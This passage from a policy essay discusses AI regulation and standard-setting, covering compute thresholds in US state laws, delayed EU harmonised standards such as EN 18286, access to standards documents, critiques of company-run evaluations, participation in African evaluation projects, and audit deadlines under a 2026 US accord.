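Legislators also copy provisional numbers from earlier measures. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to apply only until officials defined a better one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California bill, SB 1047, had already used the same number. The governor vetoed that bill, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law, also use the number.

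Mueller and Yoo argue that such thresholds become outdated quickly. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, for example, reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing power. Still, the copying does not prove that the threshold is a mistake. Legislators may have kept it because nobody offered a better measure that was as simple. Both states also apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

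### Europe's late standards

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. They shortened their procedure in October 2025, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. National standards bodies normally comment on a draft during the Enquiry, then approve the final text in a Formal Vote. Under the new rule, a draft that passes the Enquiry can skip the Formal Vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version.

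CEN and CENELEC call this measure exceptional and temporary, and the committee is supposed to start on the next version immediately. But by the time the committee answers an objection, companies may have built their procedures around the uncorrected text, which would give them a reason to resist the change.

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, and says that standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are expected to follow. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. This was nearly three and a half years after the first request.

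EN 18286 covers how a company organises and documents its work, so Europe has so far given legal backing to a management procedure rather than to a particular AI test. The strength of this backing is also unclear. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies describes a presumption of conformity for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for AI systems, but quality management is in Article 17, among the duties of the companies that provide those systems. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to request standards that support a presumption for both groups of rules.

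The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Many of those rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect. Its preamble lists late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and the main duties stay the same.

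The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. People who want stricter rules also have reason to object, since job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection. But the delay gives the committee a chance to correct its first standards before companies need them to comply with the law.

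### Who writes the documents and who can read them

| Document | Who writes it | Who can take part | Free to read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Mainly experts whom national standards bodies appoint | Usually for sale, but the public can ask the Commission for access |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the 42119 series on testing | SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and its sister body IEC | Mainly experts whom national standards bodies appoint | No |
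| "Zero drafts" | NIST, the US standards agency | Anyone can comment | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | The Forum, an association of AI developers | Member companies and experts they consult | Yes |
| Joint guidance of July 2026 | The international network of government AI institutes | Member institutes | Yes |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, resembles EN 18286. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities and review the results, but sets no minimum score for models. SC 42 covers testing in a separate series of standards, whose overview appeared in 2025. Anyone who wants to know exactly what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means has to buy the standard, as engineers once had to buy the OSI standards.

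NIST began its zero drafts in 2025, and one of the first concerns AI testing. Its staff collect suggestions from the public, publish an outline, write a draft and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. Early public input matters because a committee will probably edit the draft it receives rather than start again. The standards body then follows its own rules and may charge for the final standard, even though the draft was free.

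Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Unlike ISO, it lets anyone read its reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, but it also lets the companies that build the models decide what the reports recommend. The government institutes' guidance is also free and has no legal force, though it could influence practice because some of the institutes test leading models themselves.

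Europe's committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has tried to attract more people. Its Task Group Inclusiveness publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to help a wide range of groups take part. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. It had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group. The Commission answered that the responsible department had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the complaint is true.

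Based on two rulings by the EU's highest court, Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the public should know who writes harmonised standards. In 2016 the court treated these standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to their text.

In its reply, the Commission called standardisation a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The standards bodies must report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society. These checks can catch a draft that contradicts the law, but they are less likely to reveal a stricter option the committee never wrote down. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided at least partly with the critics and asked the Commission for more openness (European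 Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Company tests that sound like standards

Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies' own tests gain authority by association with formal standards. They call this the "standards metaphor". People accept technical rules from unelected committees partly because experts wrote them and the affected groups had a chance to object. Companies describe their evaluations in similar terms but usually design them without such a process. OpenAI, for example, has described its work on child safety as "creating industry-wide standards to protect children".

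According to Abdu and Jacobs, this language encourages people to assume that the tests are objective, that the right experts designed them, and that they work equally well for everyone. It also makes the companies look like authorities on the subjects they test. For example, a company that writes an evaluation for election misinformation can seem qualified to make election policy.

Nonprofits too use tests to gain influence. Abdu and Jacobs quote the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes AI benchmarks and calls them "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

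Abdu and Jacobs also think the metaphor can help delay regulation. Their example is Amodei's testimony to the US Senate, in which he compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said that AI testing was much less developed, and asked for more funding for research on measurement. The example is debatable, because the comparison was accurate and a regulator would need better measurements too. Their evidence consists mainly of what companies and officials have said. It is good evidence that company tests have unearned authority, but it doesn't show whether any government adopted weaker rules as a result.

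They think a standards body's approval of the existing tests would not be enough, since it could make weak tests look more authoritative. They want experts on each type of harm, along with the people it affects, to agree first on what a system should achieve. Evaluators would then design tests for those goals.

### Are formal bodies too slow?

The usual objection to setting benchmarks by committee is that AI changes too fast, and Europe's experience partly supports it. Akhtar and colleagues found that over 40% of benchmarks less than two years old had already saturated, so a committee that took three and a half years to approve a benchmark might approve one that was no longer useful.

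Mueller and Yoo make a broader case for voluntary standards from private bodies that are open to many kinds of participants. They compare these bodies with actual regulators rather than with an ideal one. They argue that regulators hear about technical changes late and then have to follow long procedures. European officials spent over a year on an AI law that assumed each system would have a particular use. Then ChatGPT became popular, and legislators had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models. Such models are less likely to surprise the engineers who build them.

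However, private bodies can also be slow. CEN and CENELEC are private and work by consensus, and their delays helped postpone the law. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that the procedures that make a standards body fair also slow it down. They also warn against standardizing too early, citing OSI, whose designers planned a complex system before they knew what would work.

Another danger is that large companies will dominate. Mueller and Yoo point out that a committee can claim consensus without unanimity if it has seriously tried to resolve objections. For example, if civil society groups make up 15% of a committee, it could still claim consensus on a proposal that most of them oppose and everyone else supports. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each type of group instead. This would protect minorities, but it would also let each group block a change, so a bad standard could become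 harder to replace.

Mueller and Yoo doubt that companies would simply move to a body with weaker rules, because the public would notice and governments might step in. This is optimistic, since most people who visited a website with a DigiNotar certificate had never heard of DigiNotar, and few people will compare two technical standards for AI. Their argument that regulation has the same weakness is stronger. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did.

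### Taking part without deciding

Even a seat on a standards committee may bring little power. Adan and colleagues distinguished two kinds of authority over an AI evaluation: design authority, which is deciding what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test requires. Three researchers independently classified each of twelve African projects from public documents, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

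| Who held authority | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders held infrastructure authority and all or part of design authority | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two with no African author in a design or analysis role |
| African teams led the design without controlling any infrastructure | 5 | Partial in three; two only reviewed existing work |
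| African teams led the design and controlled some or all of the infrastructure | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

The two projects with high independence were small. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time in one study of speech recognition. SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, had no outside funding and relied partly on volunteers. By contrast, a Barcelona team ran a study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries. African hospitals supplied the scans, and their staff received credit as co-authors but did not design the study or analyse the results. Expensive hardware was clearly not what kept them out, since the study ran on a single consumer-grade processor.

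To test whether poverty alone explained this pattern, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members of the international network of government AI institutes did in three joint exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Some others, such as Australia's, ran tests too. Neither Kenya's institute nor Canada's is recorded as running a model in any exercise, so a country's wealth does not fully explain which institutes got to run them.

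Kenya's role grew between February 2025, when its staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and July, when they also wrote tasks. But the institutes in charge scored those tasks with their own tools, even though Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili. Automated scoring in the July exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, had no institute in the network.

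Infrastructure authority and independence are linked partly by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. The study still shows that a list of participants is poor evidence of who controls a test. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models, responsibility for at least one part of the exercise and the right to publish.

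### American deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. The accord had no dates at first, but the companies and the White House agreed on some in December. Stan lists these dates, and the table combines them with the dates in two state laws.

| Date | What should happen | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six companies form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls | No |
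| 1 January 2027 | New York's reporting rules for large developers take effect | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | The six companies have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee | No |
| 2028 | Illinois begins to require annual independent audits of large developers | Yes |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York will require frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California already requires frameworks and allows 15 days for incident reports. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these developers.

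Under the accord, companies can hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. Each company could therefore choose its auditor before writing the criteria the auditor will judge it against. The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

It also does not define a qualified or independent auditor, a gap that Desai, who runs an audit firm, has pointed out. In Desai's example, a firm helps design a developer's safety controls, then accepts a narrow assignment to assess them and writes a favourable report. Customers might take the report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

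Desai also writes that audits need technical evaluators who understand how models behave. But a definition that relied too heavily on accreditation could exclude capable evaluators and protect established audit firms, much as official recognition protected the credit rating agencies.

### Which rules can change

| Rule | Who can change it | Planned review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parliament and member states; the Commission can update some parts itself | The 2024 text requires a yearly check of the lists of high-risk and banned uses, and a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that |
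| EN 18286 | JTC 21, with the Commission's approval for legal effect | Standards bodies normally review their standards within five years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies, by vote | Within five years, so by 2028 |
| White House accord | The companies and the White House | The companies aim to hold board reviews of their own compliance |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature | A state department recommends changes to key definitions every year from 2027 |

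California's yearly review is the most useful of these for correcting a provisional choice, because it covers the definitions that contain the 10^26 threshold. But the department can only make recommendations, which legislators may ignore. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the AI Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, although the formal procedure takes time.

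Under the EU's 2024 Act, the Commission can write technical specifications itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver inadequate work. Companies that follow these specifications receive the same presumption of conformity. This power makes the standards committee less able to delay the law, but using it would move the drafting to officials who may know less about the technology.

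None of the planned reviews makes a rule expire if nobody renews it. Web certificates expire automatically, but a legal reference to an AI standard stays in force until somebody acts. An expiry date would require those who want to keep the standard to get the reference renewed, though companies would need time to adapt if it lapsed.

Legislators can act quickly when enough people want the same thing. The Commission proposed the AI Act amendment in November 2025, and the EU adopted it less than eight months later. The amendment mostly gave companies more time, and few of them had a reason to oppose it. A change that costs an established group money will be harder to pass. In Illinois, the audit duty begins in 2028 and no audit firm earns anything from it yet, so the state can still define a qualified and independent auditor before firms have that income to defend.
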